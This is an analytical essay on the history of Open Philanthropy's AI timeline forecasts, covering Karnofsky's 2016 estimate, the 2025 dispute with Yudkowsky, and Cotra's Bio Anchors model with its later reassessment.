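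Karnofsky put the probability of transformative AI within 20 years (by 2036) at 10% or more. He called this view moderately robust, and said he was highly confident that a thorough investigation would give at least 1%. He wrote that without the 10% figure, AI would probably still have been a focus area, but he would not have ranked it so highly. To show that he did not assign 10% to everything he could not rule out, he gave a probability of 5% or less to meat grown from stem cells competing with ordinary meat within 20 years.

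Karnofsky relied on Muehlhauser's research in this argument for the surveys and hardware trends, which he said gave "relatively little to go on". The dates in Müller and Bostrom's survey for a 10% chance of HLMI fell within Karnofsky's 20-year period, but he believed respondents had answered more or less off the cuff. He also thought that enthusiasm might have made their dates too early, and that overlooking the field's rapid growth might have made them too late.

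Karnofsky said he would have thought quite differently if the surveyed experts had placed the 10% date much further away, or if computers had clearly been several decades from matching the brain's processing power. The survey was a real test of his view, at least for anyone who thinks off-the-cuff answers carry some information. The hardware test was easier to pass, because estimates of the brain's computing power vary so much that hardly any trend could have clearly shown that computers were decades away.

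Karnofsky used the history study to answer the objection about false alarms. He accepted that researchers had been too optimistic in at least one period, and thought there was a substantial chance that his own organisation would have believed them. But he saw little sign of similar over-optimism after the mid-1970s. He would discount researchers' claims somewhat because people tend to be enthusiastic about their own field, but did not think the history gave him much reason to discount them further. This seems a fair use of Muehlhauser's findings, although it relies on the decades with the least evidence.

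### The advisers and their list of open problems

Karnofsky gave much more weight to long conversations with three young machine learning researchers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. They were drawing up a list of "core open problems", kinds of reasoning that people can do and AI could not yet reproduce. Three other early-career researchers joined them after a meeting at Open Philanthropy's offices.

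The question behind the list was whether AI would need many specialised insights or only a few general ones. Karnofsky thought most past progress fitted the first view and recent progress gave some support to the second. Deep learning, a general method for fitting complex models to data, had improved results in one area after another. In a standard image recognition contest, the best team's error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.6% in 2015, below the 5.1% of a trained human. In March 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in four games out of five. Karnofsky considered it a real possibility that deep learning, perhaps with one to three more breakthroughs of similar scope, would be enough for transformative AI.

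He did not think the advisers' list of problems was especially long. Many of the problems might share solutions, and none clearly required decades of trial and error. The combined views of the people working on it pointed to at least a 10% chance within 20 years. He said he could have settled on a much lower figure if they had found more problems, or more varied ones, or had given lower odds themselves.

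The exercise resembled the list of missing abilities that Muehlhauser had used to set an earliest date for HLMI. But the advisers considered how likely the path was to be short and whether one advance might supply several abilities at once. They also broke the question into parts, which the survey respondents apparently had not done.

This evidence was also the hardest for outsiders to check. The advisers had not decided whether to publish their list, and Karnofsky did not describe their individual views. They were his friends, not a representative sample, and they worked on the technology whose prospects they were judging, so his worry about enthusiasts in the surveys applies to them too. He admitted most of this and did not expect the post to convince many readers. He had discussed the conclusions in confidence with a significant number of other AI researchers and saw few signs that the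 researchers found them clearly unreasonable, which is a fairly low standard.

Open Philanthropy's spending soon grew far beyond the $1.2 million it had given to the Future of Life Institute's programme in 2015. It gave $30 million to OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory whose backers had committed $1 billion. The notes to the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century* date the grant to 2016, though other sources give 2017. The notes also list whether Karnofsky regrets the grant among the interview's topics.

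### The 2025 dispute

Nearly ten years later, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky accused Open Philanthropy of having acted on long timelines all along. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025), he named two of its reports as typical: Bio Anchors, whose median date in 2020 was about 30 years away, and a report by Joe Carlsmith that put the risk of catastrophe from power-seeking AI at about 5%. He recalled staff telling him in person that MIRI's chances of funding would depend on the outlook these reports represented.

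He asked for evidence that people with shorter timelines or greater fears had controlled substantial funding before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, or that Open Philanthropy had put its reputation behind their views. He did not count conceding a 10% chance by 2036, which he compared to a well-dressed passenger on a sinking ship announcing a 10% chance of sinking within the week while somebody else tries to fill the lifeboats.

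Yudkowsky posted the same text on the Effective Altruism Forum and on LessWrong, where the thread under *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* drew the most detailed replies. One reply, apparently by the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, quoted Karnofsky's 2016 statement that the 10% figure mattered to the cause's rank. The commenter believed that most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety money had gone to work aimed at shorter timelines and higher risks than Yudkowsky described. Many staff thought their grants would make more difference if AI came soon, so they concentrated on that case whatever their median date was. A former researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Open Philanthropy funded, agreed with Yudkowsky that the funder's view around 2020 was roughly a 30-year median and a 10% risk of ruin, but thought those beliefs had made little difference to its technical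 grants.

Another commenter, almost certainly Karnofsky, wrote that he had overseen Open Philanthropy's AI risk work from 2016 to 2022. He gave his 2021 estimates as at least 10% by 2036, 50% by 2060 and two in three by 2100, which match those in *AI Timelines*, on Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes. By the time of the dispute he had moved to more than 50% by 2036, "indeed by 2031 or so". He accepted that his earlier numbers might count as bad timelines but denied that this made the decisions bad. A 10–50% chance by 2036 had seemed to him reason enough for urgency, and he had spent significant time asking what the organisation should do if it had only ten, five or three years. He added that many people with the shortest timelines had wanted less policy work and more money for alignment research, and he thought following their advice would often have made things worse.

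On funding, the replies seem stronger than the criticism. A funder can put the median at 2050, give AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2036, and spend mainly to prepare for the earlier dates. The 2016 post shows that Karnofsky was reasoning this way years before anyone accused him of ignoring early dates. The rest of the evidence is mostly the recollections of people with a stake in the answer. Nobody in the thread went through the grants to show which ones made sense only if AI came soon.

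Yudkowsky's complaint about publicity is harder to dismiss. Shlegeris, who apparently wrote the reply, said that Open Philanthropy had publicly encouraged people to plan for AI within 30 years, but conceded that this did not contradict Yudkowsky's claim. Another commenter remembered a private talk in 2018 hosted by people close to Open Philanthropy who took short timelines seriously. The hosts insisted on confidentiality because they feared that speaking openly would draw others into building AI without persuading them of the danger. If that memory is accurate, some people close to the organisation were more worried than its published reports suggested, and outsiders could not have known.

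Yudkowsky had also criticised effective altruists at Oxford. In reply, Toby Ord, a philosopher who had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, reported a 2017 exercise in which eight people, many of them well-known staff there, gave their median dates for AGI. The dates ran from 2024 to 2079, with a middle value of 2034. This is good evidence against a uniform Oxford view, but it does not show what Open Philanthropy's staff believed.

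Concern about reputation, rather than AI timelines, may have limited MIRI's funding. One commenter on LessWrong recalled Open Philanthropy writing that it could have given MIRI anything from $500,000 to $1.5 million, and that it chose the lowest amount because of the signal a larger grant would send. The same commenter had heard that academics dismissed MIRI as cranks and that staff feared for their credibility. If this second-hand rumour is true, an earlier median date for AI would not have raised the grant much.

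## Bio Anchors and later timelines work, 2017 to 2026

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a senior researcher at Open Philanthropy, circulated a draft report of more than 200 pages, known as Bio Anchors. It used the computing power of brains and the falling cost of computation to estimate when transformative AI would arrive. The report is Open Philanthropy's most detailed attempt to forecast advanced AI, and it relied on the kind of method that Muehlhauser had trusted least. It is also one of the two reports that Yudkowsky attacked in the 2025 funding dispute.

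In *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), the note accompanying her Bio Anchors report, Cotra said the numbers were still very much in flux. She asked people not to share the key graphics widely, partly because the conclusions were not yet Open Philanthropy's institutional view. The conclusions were nevertheless influential there. Karnofsky wrote in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021) that, apart from his trust in other people's judgement, nothing had influenced his thinking about timelines more than the Bio Anchors method.

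### How Cotra reached 2050

Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative model, whereas older hardware extrapolations gave the year when a computer would run as fast as a brain. Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers inside it, until it performs well. Researchers count the computation in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP.

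Nobody knew how many FLOP a transformative model would need, so Cotra used the human brain as proof that some amount is enough. She considered six answers to the question of what counts as "training" a brain. *Grokking bioanchors* (2022), a summary by Epoch AI, a group that studies AI trends, gives the median and weight for each.

| Anchor | What the training resembles | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
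| Lifetime | One brain growing from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-scale network that needs seconds or minutes of experience per lesson | 10³² | 15% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same, with minutes to days per lesson | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same, with weeks to decades per lesson | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Genome | A model as fast as a brain, with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
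| Evolution | Every nervous system since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

Cotra assigned the remaining 10% of her probability to the possibility that all six anchors were far too low. She gave the lifetime anchor little weight because human inventions are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts. That anchor also implied a substantial chance that a model trained with no more compute than AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, would be transformative. For the evolution anchor, she assumed that about 10²¹ ancestors were alive at any time, each with roughly the computing power of a nematode worm.

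The neural network anchors carry most of the weight. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, calculated them with a formula:

training FLOP = F × H × KPᵅ

F is the computation the model does in one "subjective second", the time it needs to process as much data as a person does in a second. Cotra centred it on 10¹⁶ FLOP, ten times her estimate for the brain. P is the number of parameters, around 3 × 10¹⁴, and K and α describe how quickly the need for training data grows with model size. H is the horizon length, roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. For a model that answers customer service calls, the horizon might be a single word or, at most, one call. It may be far longer for some human abilities, because natural selection tested them over whole generations.

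Cotra called the horizon length, H, her biggest uncertainty and considered values from one second to several years plausible. Because H multiplies the other terms in the estimate, training takes a thousand times as much compute if the horizon is a thousand times longer.

She then projected how much computation a developer could afford. She assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years, and that the price of computation would halve about every 2.5 years until it had fallen a millionfold. She also assumed that spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the GDP of the world's largest economy.

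The probability for a given year is the share of the requirements that a developer could meet by then. For example, a developer who can afford the equivalent of 10³⁵ FLOP with 2020 methods could meet the median requirements of four anchors, which have a combined weight of 60%, but not those of the long-horizon and evolution anchors. Cotra's full calculation, which uses a spread around each median, gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and about 78% by 2100. She rounded 2052 to 2050.

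### Muehlhauser's objections, five years on

Cotra addressed some of the weaknesses Muehlhauser had listed, but for others she only supplied a number. He had pointed out that good algorithms can make up for weak hardware. Bio Anchors accounts for this in principle by assuming that the computation required falls every year as algorithms improve.

She also had a partial answer to the objection that software was the bottleneck. In deep learning, a system gains its abilities through training instead of having programmers write them, so the difficulty of the software can be measured by how much computation the training needs. This works only if 2020 methods would produce transformative AI given enough computation, which many researchers doubted at the time.

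The brain was as poorly understood as before. Cotra spread her probability across anchors that span thirteen orders of magnitude. Muehlhauser's objection that brains do not work much like computers appears in her model as a factor of ten in F.

Bio Anchors did most to address Muehlhauser's complaint that forecasters never gave enough detail for anyone to see where they disagreed. Cotra published her spreadsheets, with conservative and aggressive versions alongside her best guess. One commenter on the draft thought her estimate of the training requirement was much too high, but still wanted every discussion of timelines to start from her framework because it let people say which input they would change.

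In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra changed some of her own inputs and moved her median to 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030 and 35% by 2036. Her main reason was that she had earlier pictured a model that could do nearly everything a remote worker does, especially scientific research, but now thought one that could automate most of the work of AI research would be enough. If AI made that research ten times faster, a decade of remaining work would take a year. A model that only had to automate AI research would also have less need to learn new skills quickly, so she put more weight on short horizons.

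A reader commenting on the update asked whether Cotra still assumed that algorithmic efficiency doubled every 2.5 years, because they had heard that newer data pointed to a doubling time of one year.

### The growth rate that was too low

Cotra needed a rate of algorithmic progress, which Muehlhauser had seen no clear way to extrapolate. She based it mainly on one study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who measured how much computation it took to match a 2012 image-recognition program. By 2019 it took 44 times less, an improvement of about 1.7 times a year.

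Cotra then chose a slower rate, a factor of about 1.3 a year. She reasoned that researchers can aim directly at a narrow benchmark, while a transformative model might need progress on several problems at once. She acknowledged that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on them than on any other main component.

Later estimates from Epoch AI put the rate for leading models at about threefold a year. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander attributes the gap to the choice of task. Image recognition was an easy problem, and researchers had already made the simple improvements. Measured progress can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks.

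Alexander writes that Cotra expected effective compute, which combines computation and algorithmic progress, to grow 3.6-fold a year, but that it actually grew 10.7-fold. The 3.6 is probably a mistake, because he also gives it as the measured growth in physical computation alone. Cotra's rates for the years after 2025 multiply to about 2.5. John Crox, whose analysis Alexander relies on, reports in *Takeoff speeds update* (2025) that a later model built on Cotra's predicted 2.5-fold growth, while actual growth was 12-fold.

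Going from GPT-3's 10²³ FLOP to 10³⁵, near the middle of Cotra's anchors, means crossing twelve orders of magnitude.

| Growth in effective compute | Years to cross | Arrival, counting from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times a year (Cotra's rates after 2025) | 30 | 2050 |
| 3.6 times a year (Alexander's figure for Cotra) | 22 | 2042 |
| 10.7 times a year (Alexander's figure for actual growth) | 12 | 2032 |
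| 12 times a year (Crox's figure for actual growth) | 11 | 2031 |

The first row matches Cotra's median, which is another reason to prefer 2.5. However, she expected a burst of spending before 2025, which this simple calculation leaves out.

Alexander blames the error mostly on algorithms, but on these figures physical computation mattered nearly as much. Correcting only the algorithmic rate cuts the 30 years to 16, and correcting only the growth in physical computation cuts them to 18. The second comparison is somewhat unfair to Cotra because of that expected burst, so algorithms were probably the larger mistake.

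### Davidson's model and Crox's update

Crox was updating a model that Tom Davidson, also of Open Philanthropy, presented in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023). Davidson kept Cotra's basic structure but dropped the assumption that hardware and algorithms improve at a fixed rate. In his model, progress depends on how much research people do, and AI takes over part of that research before it can do everything. According to Coefficient Giving's summary, his best guess was that AI able to do all cognitive tasks needs 10,000 times more effective compute than AI able to do 20% of them, weighted by economic value. His median estimate for the time between the two was three years.

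Davidson's original settings put full automation of the economy at around 2040. Crox found that faster growth in computation and algorithms moved this to late 2034. He reached 2030 only by also lowering the effective compute required for full automation from 10³⁶ to about 2 × 10³² FLOP. Alexander mentions only the growth rates when he reports the 2030 result.

The second change is much more debatable. Crox estimated that the AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, then used Davidson's curve to calculate how much more computation they would need to reach 100%. He admitted that the starting figure was hard to ground in data and that starting from 0.25% or 15% instead would shift the date substantially. This change bases the computation requirement on what existing systems can do instead of on the brain.

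### Whether the method deserves credit

Yudkowsky had rejected Bio Anchors in 2021, long before anyone could check its growth rates. In Alexander's account, Yudkowsky distrusted the anchors and expected a new approach to AI that nobody could model as steady algorithmic progress. He thought that if existing methods would succeed only in the 2050s, people would probably find better ones sooner. Karnofsky replied that most of this criticism targeted assumptions Cotra had not made. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he defended the report as a way to set limits on when transformative AI might arrive.

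In 2026, Alexander judged that Cotra was right that progress would come from scaling up computation and would be smooth enough to measure. He thought Yudkowsky was right that 2050 was too late, but because existing methods succeeded early. The new approach Yudkowsky expected has yet to appear. Alexander also found that the anchors mattered surprisingly little. The anchor based on a brain-scale network with a horizon of hours to days is close to the average of all the anchors, and using it alone barely changes the forecast. He could not tell whether this was due to good design or luck.

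There is a strong case for luck. Averaging helps when several estimates are noisy measurements of the same thing, but the computing power of prehistoric worms has no obvious bearing on how much computation engineers need. An absurdly high guess and a very low one may happen to cancel, but that is no reason to trust the process that produced them. On the other hand, if removing the strange anchors hardly changes the date, they can't have made it twenty years too late.

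The case for a new approach is harder to settle. From 2024, developers got large gains by letting models use more computation when answering, which Cotra had not modelled. Alexander treats this as a kink in the trend that is too small to matter across twelve orders of magnitude. Someone more sympathetic to Yudkowsky could fairly count it as the kind of surprise he had in mind.

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, whom Alexander quotes, makes a more practical criticism. Cotra used single values for the halving times of price and algorithmic efficiency, so the model's result did not reflect her uncertainty about them. This is probably why the model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the median forecast of 2026. For a funder deciding how seriously to take early dates, this low probability is a worse failing than a late median.

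Yudkowsky's own dates were not clearly better. A commenter on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* pointed out that Yudkowsky had made an even-odds bet in 2017 that AI would kill everyone by January 1, 2030. A single bet is weak evidence of his median date, but he had published no official forecast to compare with Cotra's.

### Newer surveys and the forecasts of 2026

Muehlhauser had asked for a larger expert survey, repeated every few years. Grace and colleagues ran such a survey in 2016, 2022 and 2023, questioning researchers who had published at leading machine learning conferences. They received 352 replies in the first round and 2,778 in the last, compared with the 29 that Muehlhauser had relied on. Respondents in 2016 gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2061, while those in 2023 gave the same chance by 2047.

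In 2023 the surveyed researchers also estimated when machines could fully automate every occupation, which sounds like nearly the same event. Their combined answer was 2116, 69 years later than their answer to the other wording. The gap suggests that many people in the larger sample were still answering on instinct. Karnofsky's *Are we trending toward transformative AI* (2021) had called the first survey the best available but noted signs that respondents had not thought very hard. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which began in 2025, regularly asks the same experts narrower questions, many of which will have known answers within a few years. That should eventually show whose judgement is good, which no survey could do in 2015.

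Most forecasts now fall well before Cotra's original median. In February 2026, Alexander put the range at the late 2020s to the 2040s, with later dates mostly coming from people who expect current methods to stall. Few people expect AGI immediately, even among those who take early dates seriously. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027* gives about a 6% chance of "powerful AI" by that date.

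Computation may not keep growing as fast as it has. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* (2026) shows that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. Physical computation for the largest training runs has grown faster than that, which can continue only while those runs take a rising share of total AI computing power. Crox had already included a slowdown in his scenarios because of the cost of ever larger data centres.

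### Scoring the 2015 predictions

Muehlhauser's firmest prediction, that HLMI would not arrive within ten years, proved right. When the ten years ended in October 2025, no machine could do the work of an ordinary roofer or nurse, even at the very high cost his test allowed. AI also fell short on non-physical work. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) extrapolated the trend in the length of tasks AI can complete and projected that 80% reliability on month-long tasks was still about four years away.

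He deserves only modest credit for this. The scientists in his preferred survey also thought HLMI was unlikely so soon, so most forecasters would have predicted the same.

The video game markers were illustrations, not Muehlhauser's own forecasts. DeepMind's Agent57 beat a human baseline on a standard set of 57 Atari games in 2020, though the full library is much larger. The guess that machines would need at least 15 years to manage every PlayStation 3 game will be wrong only if one does so before 2030. A machine finishing *Grand Theft Auto V* was a signal to start paying attention, with no date attached. It was a poor signal, because the progress that brought forecasts forward after 2020 came mainly from language models.

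The report's judgement about hardware has held up less well. Muehlhauser gave hardware trends very little weight, partly because he thought software was the bottleneck. By Alexander's figures, slightly more than half of the growth in effective compute came from physical computation, and the rest came from better algorithms. Hardware trends were therefore more informative than Muehlhauser thought, at least for anyone who also had a good estimate of algorithmic progress, which nobody had in 2016.

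Muehlhauser's 70% interval for HLMI, 10 to 120 years, began in October 2025. HLMI had not arrived by then, so the lower end was not too late. If the forecasts of 2026 are roughly right, HLMI will arrive in the first third of the interval, perhaps later than AGI because his test includes physical jobs. His interval would then be correct, but it runs to 2135, so almost any arrival date this century would fall within it.
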